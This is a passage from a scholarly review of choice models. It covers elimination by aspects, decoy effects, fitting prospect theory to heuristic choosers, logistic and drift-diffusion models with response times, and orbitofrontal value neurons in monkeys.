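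Kohli and Jedidi fitted an elimination tree and a nested logit model to the choices of 210 people travelling between Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne by car, bus, train or plane. The models fitted equally well when they contained only constants for the different ways of travelling. When the researchers added costs, travel times and facts about the travellers, the tree correctly predicted 81.6 per cent of choices that hadn't been used to fit it, compared with 70.3 per cent for nested logit. Both models had 11 parameters. The tree predicts well in a simple form, but a nested logit model would fit as well if its nesting parameters could also depend on costs and travel times. The tree's better predictions therefore aren't strong evidence that the travellers were eliminating options.

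Which process people use still matters. Planners estimate the value of travel time from how passengers seem to trade minutes against money. If passengers eliminate any journey over an hour, cutting a journey from 65 minutes to 58 could attract many of them, while cutting it from 55 to 48 might attract none. An average price per minute would predict the effect of either change poorly. Batley and Daly warn of serious errors in interpretation and forecasting, and note that some passengers may eliminate options while others maximise utility, or that one passenger may do both in turn.

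Observing which options people shortlist would help, but might not be enough. In *Random Collection*, Vu (2025) studied data on which set of options a person selects from a menu, and found that eliminating by a single aspect predicts the same patterns as two models with different motivations. In one, the chooser picks a category at random and keeps everything on the menu that belongs to it.

### Decoys

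Some choices rule out both random utility and elimination by aspects. Suppose half of all tenants choose a flat that costs £1,000 a month and is 15 minutes from work over one that costs £900 and is 30 minutes away. A letting agent then adds a third flat, which costs £1,050 and is also 15 minutes away. It is clearly worse than the £1,000 flat but not clearly worse than the £900 one, because it is closer to work. If the £1,000 flat's share rises to 60 per cent, the third flat has worked as a decoy.

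No mixture of rankings can explain the decoy effect, because the effect violates regularity. This is also true if each tenant has a fixed ranking that differs from other tenants' rankings, as long as the groups that see the two menus are otherwise alike. Elimination by aspects can't explain the effect either, because every order of aspects amounts to a ranking of the options. Tversky built the model to explain why similar options reduce each other's share of choices, but a decoy increases the share of the option it most resembles.

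Marketing researchers have reported this effect, often called the attraction effect, since the early 1980s. It may depend on how they present the options. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin (2014) found that it typically disappeared when people could taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading a number for every attribute. The effect may therefore be less common in ordinary shopping than in experiments. But even if it occurs only with numerical descriptions, it shows that people don't always choose using a fixed set of rankings.

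It doesn't show that they lack a utility stage, since a tenant might give each flat a total but raise the £1,000 flat's total after noticing that it is better than the decoy. Models that let the menu affect the choice in this way are more flexible than those they replace. But according to *Extending the bounds of rationality* (2006), a complex model may fit existing choices better only because it is fitting noise, and then predict new ones less well.

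## Risky choice: fitting prospect theory to people who use simple rules

Prospect theory is the best-known psychological model of how people choose between gambles. It has a utility stage, which gives each gamble a value. Researchers often treat its fitted curves as measures of how a person feels about money and risk, but they can also fit these curves to the choices of someone who follows a simple rule and never values a gamble. The fit is usually imperfect, and how close it is depends on the rule and the gambles.

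### Two explanations of the same choices

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992. In the simplest case, a gamble gives a chance p of winning x and otherwise nothing. Its value is

V = w(p) × v(x).

The value function, v, converts money into subjective value. For a gain of x pounds, it is usually x^α, with α between 0 and 1, so each extra pound adds less value than the one before. The lower α is, the faster the curve flattens. A loss of the same size has the value −λx^α, where λ is normally above 1 because losses tend to weigh more heavily than gains.

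The weighting function, w, converts the chance of winning into a decision weight. One common version is

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

If γ and δ are both 1, the weight equals the probability. Lowering γ flattens the middle of the curve, so differences between mid-range probabilities matter less. Raising δ lifts the whole curve. If a gamble has two positive prizes, the larger gets the weight w(p) and the smaller gets 1 − w(p).

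Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *The Priority Heuristic* (2006), proposed a rule that needs neither curve. Someone choosing between two gambles that can't lose money makes up to three comparisons:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of those minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble that is less likely to pay only its minimum.
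3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

The chooser rounds the tenth to the nearest "prominent number", such as 10, 20, 50 or 100. For losses, the steps are the same, but the chooser prefers the smaller loss, or the higher chance of the smaller loss.

The table applies both models to two choices that Kahneman and Tversky gave participants in the 1970s. The values are calculated with parameters that Andreas Glöckner and Thorsten Pachur published in 2012 (α = 0.68, γ = 0.73 and δ = 0.99).

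| Choice | Values in prospect theory | What decides under the priority heuristic | Majority choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4,000, or 3,000 for certain | 206 and 231 | Minimum gains (0 and 3,000) | 3,000 for certain (80% of people) |
| 20% chance of 4,000, or 25% chance of 3,000 | 74 and 71 | Maximum gains (4,000 and 3,000) | 20% chance of 4,000 (65%) |

In the first choice, a tenth of the largest gain is 400, which rounds to 500. The minimum gains differ by 3,000, which is more than 500, so the chooser stops there and takes the option with the higher minimum. In the second, both minimum gains are zero, and their probabilities, 80 and 75 per cent, are too close to settle the choice, so the chooser takes the option with the larger prize.

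Both models predict both majorities, but expected utility theory can't. Someone who takes the certain 3,000 must value it at more than 80 per cent of what 4,000 is worth to them, but someone who takes the 20 per cent chance of 4,000 must value 3,000 at less than 80 per cent. Prospect theory resolves the conflict by weighting an 80 per cent chance at 0.73 and a 20 per cent chance at 0.26. The priority heuristic predicts the two choices from different comparisons, without distorting anything. Brandstätter and colleagues therefore argue that the overweighting of small probabilities is an interpretation of people's choices that depends on assuming they multiply values by weights.

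The models can't predict the same choices for every set of gambles. The priority heuristic, which is related to Tversky's threshold rule, predicts a cycle of preferences among the gambles he used in 1969. Prospect theory can't produce that cycle with any parameters, because it assigns each gamble a fixed value.

### What the fitted curves look like

Pachur, Suter and Hertwig (2017), in *How the twain can meet*, asked what a researcher would find by fitting prospect theory to the choices of people who use rules like this one. They simulated the choices that five rules would produce in 180 pairs of two-outcome gambles. A third of the pairs offered only gains, a third only losses and a third a mixture, and the gambles in each pair had fairly similar expected values. They then fitted prospect theory to each rule's choices, keeping α and γ between 0 and 1 as the theory normally requires.

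| Rule | What it chooses | α | γ | δ for gains | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | The gamble with the better worst outcome | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 91% |
| Maximax | The gamble with the better best outcome | 0.90 | 0.10 | 4.76 | 95% |
| Priority heuristic | See the steps above | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 73% |
| Least-likely | The gamble with the lower chance of its worst outcome | 0.04 | 0.90 | 2.81 | 63% |
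| Most-likely | The gamble whose likeliest outcome is better | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.72 | 59% |

The last column shows how often the fitted model made the same choice as the rule. Guessing would match half the time.

A person who uses minimax compares gambles only by their worst outcomes. Prospect theory imitates this rule by putting almost all the weight on the smaller prize, however likely that prize is. With the parameters in the table, a 10 per cent chance of the larger prize gets a weight of about 3 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance gets about 5 per cent. A researcher might conclude from these weights that the person badly distorts probabilities, even though the person never uses them.

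The least-likely rule has the same effect on the value function. With α at 0.04, a prize ten times as large is worth only 10 per cent more. The curve is this flat because the rule uses amounts only to identify each gamble's worst outcome, then compares the probabilities of those outcomes. Someone who valued every extra pound equally and someone who lost interest after the first ten would make the same choices by this rule and get the same fitted curve. The curve therefore contains no information about how either person values money, although economists would normally take such a flat curve to mean that a person soon stops caring about extra money.

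The fitted value functions also depend on the limits that researchers put on the parameters. When Pachur and colleagues fitted the same simulated choices but allowed α to go above 1, the value functions for minimax, maximax and the most-likely rule changed from nearly straight to steeply upward-curving for gains, as if each extra pound were worth more than the last.

Prospect theory fits minimax and maximax choices well because minimax always depends on the worst outcome and maximax on the best. Under the most-likely rule, the choice depends sometimes on the larger prize and sometimes on the smaller one. To fit these choices, the weighting curve would have to jump from almost 0 to almost 1 at a probability of 50 per cent. This requires a γ well above 1, which the usual limits rule out, so the fit is poor. It improved considerably when Pachur and colleagues relaxed the limits.

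The same rule can also produce different curves with different gambles. Pachur and colleagues built three sets of gambles in which the priority heuristic's first comparison settled 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the choices, and probabilities settled the rest. The fitted γ was 0.30, 0.49 and 0.94 respectively. A researcher who tested one person on the first set and another on the last might report that the second was much more sensitive to probability, even if both used the same rule.

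Pachur and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that the parameters can be used to detect what people attend to. They tested this with 80 students in Basel, who chose between medications with possible side effects and between gambles with possible losses of money. Each student first said how much they would pay to avoid each side effect, and the researchers used these sums as the losses in the gambles. The fitted γ was lower in the medical choices than in the gambles (0.32 against 0.44) and δ was much higher (4.53 against 1.54), which is roughly the pattern that results from fitting prospect theory to minimax choices involving losses.

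When the researchers then classified each student directly, minimax described 36 per cent of them in the medical choices and 5 per cent in the monetary ones. Many students seem to have chosen the medication with the milder side effect and paid little attention to how likely it was. The classification considered only minimax, maximising expected value and guessing, so some of these students may have used another rule. But an earlier study by Pachur and others, which recorded what people looked at, also found that they paid less attention to probabilities in medical choices.

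### Telling the models apart

Because the match is imperfect, choices can help distinguish the models. In another simulation, Pachur and colleagues generated 180 choices from prospect theory or one of the five rules, reversed some at random, and used a statistical procedure to infer which model had produced them. The procedure identified the correct model every time, even with a third of the choices reversed.

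Identifying a rule from its fitted curves alone was much harder. When only 12 of the 180 choices were reversed, the procedure misclassified the maximax rule as the most-likely rule 89 per cent of the time. So a researcher who suspects a particular rule should compare it with prospect theory directly. The simulation also assumed that the true model was among the candidates and that each person used it throughout. Either assumption may fail with real data.

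Brandstätter and colleagues had compared the models on real choices, using 260 pairs of gambles from four published studies. The priority heuristic predicted 87 per cent of the majority choices and prospect theory 77 per cent. They took prospect theory's parameters from other studies so that fitting noise would not inflate its score. When they instead fitted the parameters to the same choices they used to test it, its accuracy was between 87 and 99 per cent, depending on the study.

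A model can predict what most people choose without describing how any one of them chooses. Glöckner and Pachur tested predictions of individuals' choices in 2012, and prospect theory did better than the priority heuristic and 12 other heuristics.

The heuristic also predicts choices badly when one gamble is much better than the other. In one pair, people chose between a 74 per cent chance of 88 points and an 86 per cent chance of 19. The minimum gain is zero in both gambles, but the chance of getting it is 12 percentage points lower in the second, so the heuristic picks that gamble without comparing the prizes. Most people took the first, whose expected value is about four times as high. Across 450 further pairs of gambles, the heuristic predicted best when the expected values were close and did little better than chance when they were furthest apart.

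Brandstätter and colleagues reply that the heuristic is meant for difficult choices. They suggest that people first check whether one difference is much larger than the others, and use the heuristic only if none is. That may be right, but people would then have to compare a gap in prizes with a gap in probabilities, which the heuristic was supposed to avoid.

Michael Birnbaum devised a pair of choices that causes trouble for both models. In each, people choose an urn and draw one of its 100 marbles:

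| | First urn | Second urn |
|---|---|---|
| Original choice | 85 marbles pay $100, 10 pay $50 and another 5 pay $50 | 85 pay $100, another 10 pay $100 and 5 pay $7 |
| Same choice, combined | 85 pay $100 and 15 pay $50 | 95 pay $100 and 5 pay $7 |

The two rows differ only in whether marbles with equal prizes are listed together. Yet 63 per cent of people took the second urn in the original choice, and only 20 per cent did in the combined one. The priority heuristic predicts the first urn both times because its minimum prize is higher. The 1992 version of prospect theory gives each urn the same value in both rows, so it can't explain the change either.

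### Where people look

People who value each gamble separately should mostly look back and forth between a prize and its probability, while people who use the priority heuristic should more often look from one gamble's minimum gain to the other's. Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues tested these predictions in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (2013), using a program that hid each number behind a box until the participant clicked on it. All three inventors of the heuristic are among the paper's four authors.

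Forty students in Berlin made 24 choices between gambles with similar expected values. The researchers assumed that everyone would begin by reading each number once and worked out how often each kind of move should follow that first reading.

| Share of all moves | Valuing each gamble | Priority heuristic | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between an outcome and its own probability | 57% | 42–50% | 35–38% |
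| Between the two gambles on the same attribute | 14% | 25–33% | 23–26% |

The heuristic came closer on both measures, but other findings count against it. The students opened the boxes for the maximum outcomes slightly more often than those for the minimum outcomes, which the heuristic says people should check first. They also opened no more boxes when the heuristic needed three comparisons than when it needed one. Eric Johnson and others had earlier run 28 tests of the heuristic's predictions about search. The results went in the predicted direction in 11 tests and in the opposite direction in three, and the other 14 showed no clear difference.

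In several earlier studies, people moved between parts of the same gamble much more than these students did. Pachur and colleagues think the layout may be responsible, since some of those studies drew a line between the gambles or grouped each prize with its probability. If so, people may value whole gambles with one layout and compare attributes with another, much as Tversky expected voters to do in different kinds of election campaign.

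A second experiment, with 40 students in Basel, used only pairs on which the heuristic and prospect theory disagreed. Prospect theory predicted 75 per cent of choices when one gamble's expected value was five or six times the other's, and 38 per cent in the difficult choices, where the expected values were about equal. The heuristic predicted the rest. The students also moved between gambles slightly more in the difficult choices, as they would if some had switched to comparing attributes.

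The result for the difficult choices is weaker evidence against a utility stage than it looks, because Pachur and colleagues used parameters estimated from other people. When two gambles have equal expected values, a more sharply curved value function favours the one with the better chance of winning, the choice the heuristic also predicts. These students may have assigned a value to every gamble and disliked risk more than the people who supplied the parameters.

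### Curves made from remembered amounts

In the simulations, prospect theory's curves came from rules that ignore information. They could also come from decision by sampling, a theory by Stewart, Chater and Brown. In this theory, the chooser only counts how often each amount is larger than other amounts they remember. The chance that an amount x is the larger one in a comparison is the share of those other amounts that are below x.

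Suppose one person has recently seen prizes of £5, £10, £20, £40 and £100. For this person, £40 is larger than three of the other four amounts, so it is the larger amount in 75 per cent of comparisons. Another person has seen £20, £40, £60, £80 and £100, so £40 is the larger amount in only 25 per cent. For both people, £100 is always the larger amount. If we plot these percentages against the amounts, the first person's curve rises steeply and then flattens, while the second person's is a straight line.

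A researcher who treated the percentages as utilities would expect the first person to prefer a certain £40, with an expected utility of 0.75, to a 60 per cent chance of £100, with an expected utility of 0.6. The researcher would expect the second person to prefer the gamble, because the certain £40 has a utility of only 0.25 for them. The two people might seem to have different attitudes to risk, although they differ only in which prizes they have seen.

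The same reasoning can explain why losses weigh more than gains. People make many small payments but receive money less often and in larger sums. A loss of £100 is therefore larger than most of the payments they remember, while a gain of £100 is larger than a smaller share of the sums they remember receiving.

A person's curve stays the same as long as the remembered amounts do, so a researcher has to change those amounts to distinguish the curve from a utility function. Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015) did this in *On the origin of utility, weighting, and discounting functions* by varying the sums of money, probabilities and delays in the choices they gave people. The fitted curves changed shape as decision by sampling predicts. Stewart and colleagues concluded that there is "no stable mapping" between an amount and its subjective value, which would undermine both prospect theory and expected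 utility theory.

Alempaki, Canic and colleagues (2019) dispute this in *Re-examining how utility and weighting functions get their shapes*, which they called a "quasi-adversarial collaboration". Their team of economists and psychologists included Stewart. They found the same effect in new experiments, but they also found it in versions where decision by sampling predicted no change. When they compared people's choices directly, without fitting a model, the effect disappeared. Their simulations suggested that the curves may change because the fitted model is slightly wrong, and the size and direction of the error depend on the amounts on offer.

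The priority heuristic's changing γ is an example of the same problem, since the rule stayed the same and only the gambles changed. The reanalysis removes much of the support that the 2015 experiments gave to decision by sampling. But it is another reason not to treat a fitted curve as a measure of what money is worth to someone, because the curve can change even when the person's values and way of choosing stay the same.

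### Rules that make mistakes

Researchers usually fit prospect theory with an error term, which lets it predict, for example, that someone will take a gamble 70 per cent of the time. Most heuristics predict a single choice with certainty, although people often choose differently when they see the same gambles again. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2024), in *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty*, argue that this mismatch makes comparisons between prospect theory and heuristics unfair and can hide real differences between them.

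One proposal is to keep each rule as it is and add one parameter for how often people make errors. They could make these errors at the end, when they compare the options on the feature the rule has selected, or earlier. For example, someone using the priority heuristic might misjudge whether two minimum gains differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, and so go on to compare probabilities when they should have stopped.

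Spiliopoulos and Hertwig also criticise counting only how many choices a model gets right, which makes different models look more alike than they are. Suppose a person chooses the first of two gambles 60 times out of 100. A model that predicts a 55 per cent chance of that choice and one that predicts a 95 per cent chance both score 60, although the first describes the person far better.

Two models can predict the same choice and still be distinguishable if they predict different rates of error. Suppose one gamble pays £20 or £100 and another pays £19 or £30, each with equal chances. Minimax and prospect theory both predict the first gamble. But minimax compares only the lowest prizes, which differ by £1, so someone who uses it and sometimes makes errors should quite often take the second gamble, whereas someone who weighs all the prizes should almost never do so.

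## The logistic choice curve and what response times add

A model that predicts how often people slip needs a formula for it. The most common one makes the chance of choosing x over y depend on the difference between their utilities:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y))/s)).

Here s is the amount of noise in the person's choices. With s at 1, a difference of zero gives 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73, a difference of 2 gives 88 and a difference of 4 gives 98. Plotted against the difference, these percentages form the S-shaped logistic curve. Researchers often fit it to choices and treat the fitted values of u as utilities. But at least four mechanisms produce this curve, and some of them don't involve utilities.

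### Four ways to the same curve

The logistic curve follows from Luce's rule. With two options, dividing the top and bottom of v(x)/(v(x) + v(y)) by v(x) gives 1/(1 + v(y)/v(x)). If u is the logarithm of v, this is the logistic curve with s = 1. The algebra works whatever v measures. A customer's v for ham could be how much they like ham or how strong their habit of ordering it is.

In the version most economists use, each option has a fixed utility, u, plus a random error, and the person takes the option with the higher total, U. The choices follow the logistic curve if the errors are independent and come from an extreme value distribution, in which the chance of an error below z is exp(−e^(−z)). We can show this by converting each total into a waiting time, e^(−U), so that the highest total becomes the shortest wait. With these errors, each wait is distributed like the time a radioactive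 atom takes to decay, with a rate of e^u. If the waits for options x and y start together, the chance that x's ends first is x's share of the combined rate, e^u(x)/(e^u(x) + e^u(y)), which is Luce's rule again. So this utility maximiser chooses each option with the same probability as someone who has two urges and acts on whichever comes first.

People may also know what they like but not exactly what is on offer. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, modelled a chooser who can study the options first but finds studying costly. Suppose two options look equally good beforehand, and the cost is s times the information gained, as Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures it. If the true utilities are u(x) and u(y), choosing x with probability P yields, on average,

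P × u(x) + (1 − P) × u(y) − s[P ln(2P) + (1 − P) ln(2(1 − P))].

The part in square brackets is the information needed to move the chance of choosing x from one half to P. At the best P, a small increase would add as much utility from the choice as it would take away through the extra attention required, which happens when u(x) − u(y) = s ln(P/(1 − P)). Rearranging this gives the logistic curve, with s now the utility given up per unit of information. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, showed that for given prior beliefs, inattention can predict the same choices as any model that adds random errors to utilities, if the utility given up for information is measured in other ways. The mechanisms do predict different choices on some larger menus. Luce's rule gives a duplicate sandwich its own share of the choices, as it did with the similar tours,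 but an inattentive chooser treats two identical sandwiches as one option.

The last mechanism is accumulation. Suppose a customer thinks about lunch until one sandwich is five thoughts ahead, and each thought is for ham with probability 0.6 and for cheese with probability 0.4. Swapping ham and cheese in any sequence of thoughts that ends in choosing ham gives a sequence that ends in choosing cheese. The ham sequence has five more thoughts for ham than for cheese, so it is (0.6/0.4)^5, or 7.6, times as likely as the swapped one. The odds on ham are therefore 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88 per cent. The logarithm of these odds is the required lead times the log-odds of a single thought, so the choices again follow a logistic curve.

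Making the steps very small and frequent turns this into the drift diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s. Evidence moves towards the better option at an average rate v, called the drift (not to be confused with Luce's v), with random noise of unit size on top. The person chooses x when the evidence reaches a threshold a, or y when it reaches −a. The chance of choosing x is then

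P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va)).

Only the model with random errors clearly has a utility stage, because it gives each option a total and compares the totals. Luce's rule needs only a tendency to respond. In the model of costly attention, the options have payoffs, but the chooser needs only a signal about which one to take, and the model doesn't specify how they get it. The diffusion model tracks one number over time for the pair, with no separate number for either option. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) observe in *Time Will Tell* that psychologists usually present it without mentioning utilities. Economists add them by assuming that the drift depends on the difference between two utilities.

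### Strength of preference or lack of noise

In the logistic formula, the difference in utility is always divided by the noise, s. Someone with a difference of 4 and noise of 2 therefore has the same choice probabilities as someone with a difference of 2 and noise of 1. If a researcher sets s to 1 for everyone, as is common, the less noisy of two people with the same utilities will seem to have stronger preferences. One person's choices can show that the step in utility from cheese to ham is twice the step from houmous to cheese, but only if the noise is the same for both pairs.

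In the diffusion model, the drift and the threshold are confounded in the same way, because the choice probability depends only on their product. One person might have a drift of 1 and a threshold of 1, and another a drift of 0.5 and a threshold of 2. Both would choose the better option 88 per cent of the time. The second person finds the options harder to tell apart but waits for more evidence.

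Their response times differ, though. The evidence ends at a with probability P and at −a otherwise, so it ends on average at a(2P − 1), which equals a × tanh(va). It moves towards that point at an average rate of v, so the mean decision time is

T = (a/v) × tanh(va).

This is 0.76 for the first person and 3.05 for the second. We can also work backwards. For the second person, odds of 88 to 12 imply that va = 1, and a mean time of 3.05 then requires a = 2 and v = 0.5.

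*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) argues that response times are especially useful when preferences are strong. With a threshold of 2, people with drifts of 1.5 and 3 both choose the better option more than 99.7 per cent of the time. It would take hundreds of choices to tell them apart by choices alone, but the person with a drift of 3 responds in half the time, 0.67 against 1.33.

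Response times don't remove the need to choose a unit. If the drift, the threshold and the noise all double, the choices and response times stay the same. So response times can be used to estimate how large a difference is relative to the noise in someone's evidence, but not whether one person cares more about lunch than another person does.

### A preference without assumptions about noise

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that if we drop the logistic curve and let the noise have any shape, choices between two options reveal nothing about which has the higher average utility. In their example, someone chooses between £1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of £20. The utility of an amount m is m^α, and on each occasion α is equally likely to take any value between 0.4 and 1.4. This person takes the £1 whenever α is below 1, which is 60 per cent of the time. But the gamble has the higher average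 utility, 1.05 compared with 1 for the certain pound, because the person sometimes strongly prefers it.

That result depends on the scale. If we instead valued the gamble on each occasion at the certain sum the person would swap for it, its average value would be about 88p, and the certain pound would be better. So "preferred" here means having the higher average utility on the scale the model uses.

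Their main theorem uses response times to recover this preference. It assumes that people choose faster when the difference in utility at that moment is larger, and that this relationship is the same whichever option they choose. Then x is at least as good as y if, at every moment, the person is at least as likely to have already chosen x as y. Suppose a customer takes ham 60 times and cheese 40 times. If ham is never behind, leading for example 20 to 10 after one second and 45 to 25 after two, the customer prefers ham. If cheese leads after one second, the condition fails, because those quick choices could come from rare but very strong preferences for cheese.

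The proof relies on the fact that the choices made by a given time are those in which the utility difference was larger than some amount d. The condition therefore means that, for every d, the difference is at least as likely to exceed d in x's favour as in y's, so the average difference can't favour y. A researcher doesn't need to know which d corresponds to which time.

If the researcher is willing to assume more about the noise, times add more:

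| Assumption about noise | What choices show | What times add |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing about average utility | Which option is better, in some cases |
| Symmetric for each pair | Which option is better in each pair offered | How some options compare that were never offered together |
| Symmetric, with the same shape for every pair | Also how two options compare if both were offered against a third | How often people would choose each of those two |

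*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) describes how this works on data from Clithero's snack experiment. The condition in the theorem revealed a preference in just over 60 per cent of the cases where people's choices varied. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also used 31 people's choices between each of 17 snacks and one reference snack to predict how they would choose between pairs of the 17. When a person usually chose both snacks in a pair over the reference, the snacks were ranked by how soon the person had chosen each one in half of all trials. About 80 per cent of the predictions were correct, compared with 74 per cent for a logit model. Where the ranking depended on times alone, about 65 per cent were correct, which is only modestly better than guessing.

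Benkert and colleagues applied the condition to choices that violate stochastic transitivity, like those of Tversky's students. They report that a sizeable fraction of these choices reveal intransitive preferences, so transitive preferences with added noise can't explain them. If the assumption about timing is right, this is better evidence against a fixed utility for each option than choice proportions could provide.

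### Estimating utilities from choices and times

Berlinghieri, Krajbich and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring utility with diffusion models*, assume that the diffusion model is correct and use it to estimate utilities. The drifts can come from differences in utility only if they add up, so the drift for ham over houmous has to equal the drift for ham over cheese plus the drift for cheese over houmous. If they do, we can set the utility of houmous to zero and use each sandwich's drift against houmous as its utility.

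The log-odds of observed choices rarely add up exactly, so the estimator first adjusts them. If the log-odds are 1 for ham over cheese, 0.5 for cheese over houmous and 1.2 for ham over houmous, it changes them to 0.9, 0.4 and 1.3, the closest values for which the first two sum to the third. It then uses the mean response times to find the threshold, which converts the log-odds into drifts. Because of the adjustment, the estimator produces utilities even when no utilities fit the observed choices, so a researcher has to test separately whether the drifts add up.

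Berlinghieri and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments. In one, 20 people learned how often each of six Japanese characters gave a fixed reward, from 20 to 80 per cent of the time, and then chose between them. In the other, 70 people learned what different colours were worth and then chose between arrays of six coloured squares, each worth the sum of its squares. On average, the estimated utilities rose linearly with the chance of a reward and almost linearly with its size. The estimates for individuals were closer to linear than those from a logistic regression on choices alone for the arrays, but the two methods did not differ significantly for the characters. Estimates that are closer to linear are more accurate only if people's true utilities are linear, which seems reasonable when they are trying to earn as many points as possible.

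Response times can change conclusions that matter to economists, such as how patient people are. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, score each choice as 1 or −1 and estimate the average score divided by the average time. In the simple diffusion model this ratio is v/a, so it is proportional to the drift if the threshold is fixed. They fitted their model to 100 choices per person between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, then used it to predict 40 more, and about 6 per cent of the predictions were wrong. Including response times improved the predictions and gave higher estimates of patience than using choices alone.

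### How much depends on the model

A recorded response time includes the time spent reading the options and pressing a button, as well as deciding. If reading and pressing together take 0.5 seconds and a researcher ignores them, the person with a drift of 1 and a threshold of 1 will seem to have a drift of 0.78 and a threshold of 1.29. In both of Berlinghieri and colleagues' datasets, people also chose between two high-value options faster than the model predicts. Only the difference in utility should matter in the model, so a researcher could mistake this speed for a stronger preference.

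The simple model also predicts that wrong choices take as long as right ones, because each sequence of evidence has a mirror image of the same length. But in difficult tasks, wrong choices are often faster. Modellers deal with this by letting the starting point vary from one choice to the next, and many let the drift vary too. Each addition improves the fit but makes the model harder to refute.

*Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time* (Jones and Dzhafarov, 2014) shows that when such variation can take any form, diffusion models and linear ballistic accumulation models can be translated into each other, and neither type makes predictions of its own. In linear ballistic accumulation, each option has a counter that rises at a steady rate during a choice, and the first counter to reach a threshold determines the choice. The rates vary from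 choice to choice, and if they can have any distribution, the model can fit any record of choices and times. For example, when a customer takes ham after two seconds, we can suppose that ham's counter rose by half the threshold per second and cheese's rose more slowly. Doing the same for every choice reproduces the whole record.

Smith, Ratcliff and McKoon (2014), in *The Diffusion Model Is Not a Deterministic Growth Model*, objected to treating the diffusion model this way, because noise during each choice is central to it. *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014) adds that nobody has proposed a model with arbitrarily flexible distributions. This is a good defence of the models people use, which assume particular distributions and can therefore be contradicted by data. But a drift estimated from response times then depends partly on those assumptions, which researchers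 often choose for convenience.

The theorem of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues makes no assumptions about the distribution of utilities, but it does assume that larger utility differences produce faster choices. They prove that any record of choices and times for a single pair of options fits some model with this property, so data from one pair can never refute the assumption. Support for it comes from other experiments, which show, for example, that people take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close, and longer to choose between options they have rated about equally.

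People choosing between snacks also may not be accumulating independent pieces of evidence. Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024), in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, contrast this task with judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. When people judge the dots, the errors in successive glimpses are mostly unrelated, so they average out. But someone craving salt will probably still crave it a moment later, so thinking for longer won't average the craving away.

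Zylberberg and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people said what they would pay for each of 60 snacks, up to $3, and then made 210 choices between pairs. People chose the snack they had valued more highly only 64 per cent of the time. The researchers could predict the choices better by raising a snack's value each time a person chose it and lowering it each time they rejected it, by an average of 18 cents. The updated values also predicted response times better, although they hadn't been calculated from those times. Part of the improvement could come from correcting inaccurate initial ratings. But when people saw the same pair twice, they were less likely to repeat their choice the further apart the two occasions were, which inaccurate ratings wouldn't explain. So some of what a logistic model treats as noise seems to be a change in what people want.

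If the diffusion model holds, with independent evidence and a stable threshold, response times separate the drift from the threshold, but they don't show how the person arrives at the drift. Someone who gives each of two flats an overall score and someone who compares them attribute by attribute can both put the same flat 2 points ahead, which gives both people a drift of 2. If they also have the same noise and threshold, the model predicts the same choice probabilities and the same distribution of response times for both.

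But drifts can rule out some ways of comparing attributes. The chooser who squares each gap prefers flat A to B, B to C and C to A by 2 points each. If those points are drifts, A's drift over C would have to be 2 + 2 = 4 for utilities to exist, but it is −2. When the difference functions are linear, the drifts always add up, so a chooser who compares attributes that way passes the test for utilities without computing any.

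## Monkeys choosing between juices: is there a utility signal in the brain?

If choices and response times can't show whether someone scores whole flats, brain recordings might, because only someone who does has to produce a number for each flat. Since about 2000, neuroscientists have looked for such a number, mostly in monkeys choosing between fruit juices. They have focused on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain just behind the eyes.

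### From choices to a scale, and from the scale to neurons

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded from single neurons while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. A monkey that prefers juice A will still choose juice B if offered enough of it. The ratio of amounts at which it chooses each juice half the time gives the juices' relative value.

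In later work, Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory estimated this ratio by fitting an S-shaped curve to the choices:

P(B over A) = Φ(a₀ + a₁ ln(q_B/q_A)).

Here q_A and q_B are the amounts on offer, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which looks much like the logistic curve. The monkey is indifferent when the part in brackets is zero, so the relative value is ρ = e^(−a₀/a₁). If a₀ is −3.3 and a₁ is 3, one drop of A is worth about three drops of B. The monkey then chooses four drops of B over one of A about 80 per cent of the time, but chooses two drops of B over one of A only 11 per cent of the time. A smaller a₁ would flatten the curve, so choices would be more variable.

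The researchers used ρ to put every offer on one scale, then looked for neurons whose firing followed that scale. They found three groups. The table shows what cells from each group would track if one drop of A is worth three of B, with values measured in drops of B.

| Offer | Usual choice | Offer value cell for B | Chosen value cell | Chosen juice cell for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | A | 2 | 3 | high |
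| 2 drops of A or 2 of B | A | 2 | 6 | high |
| 1 drop of A or 4 of B | B | 4 | 4 | low |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | B | 6 | 6 | low |

Most offer value cells fire faster as the value rises, but about a quarter fire more slowly.

Padoa-Schioppa interprets the offer value cells as the input to a decision and the other two groups as its output. If so, the orbitofrontal cortex both computes the options' values and compares them, which would make it a full utility stage.

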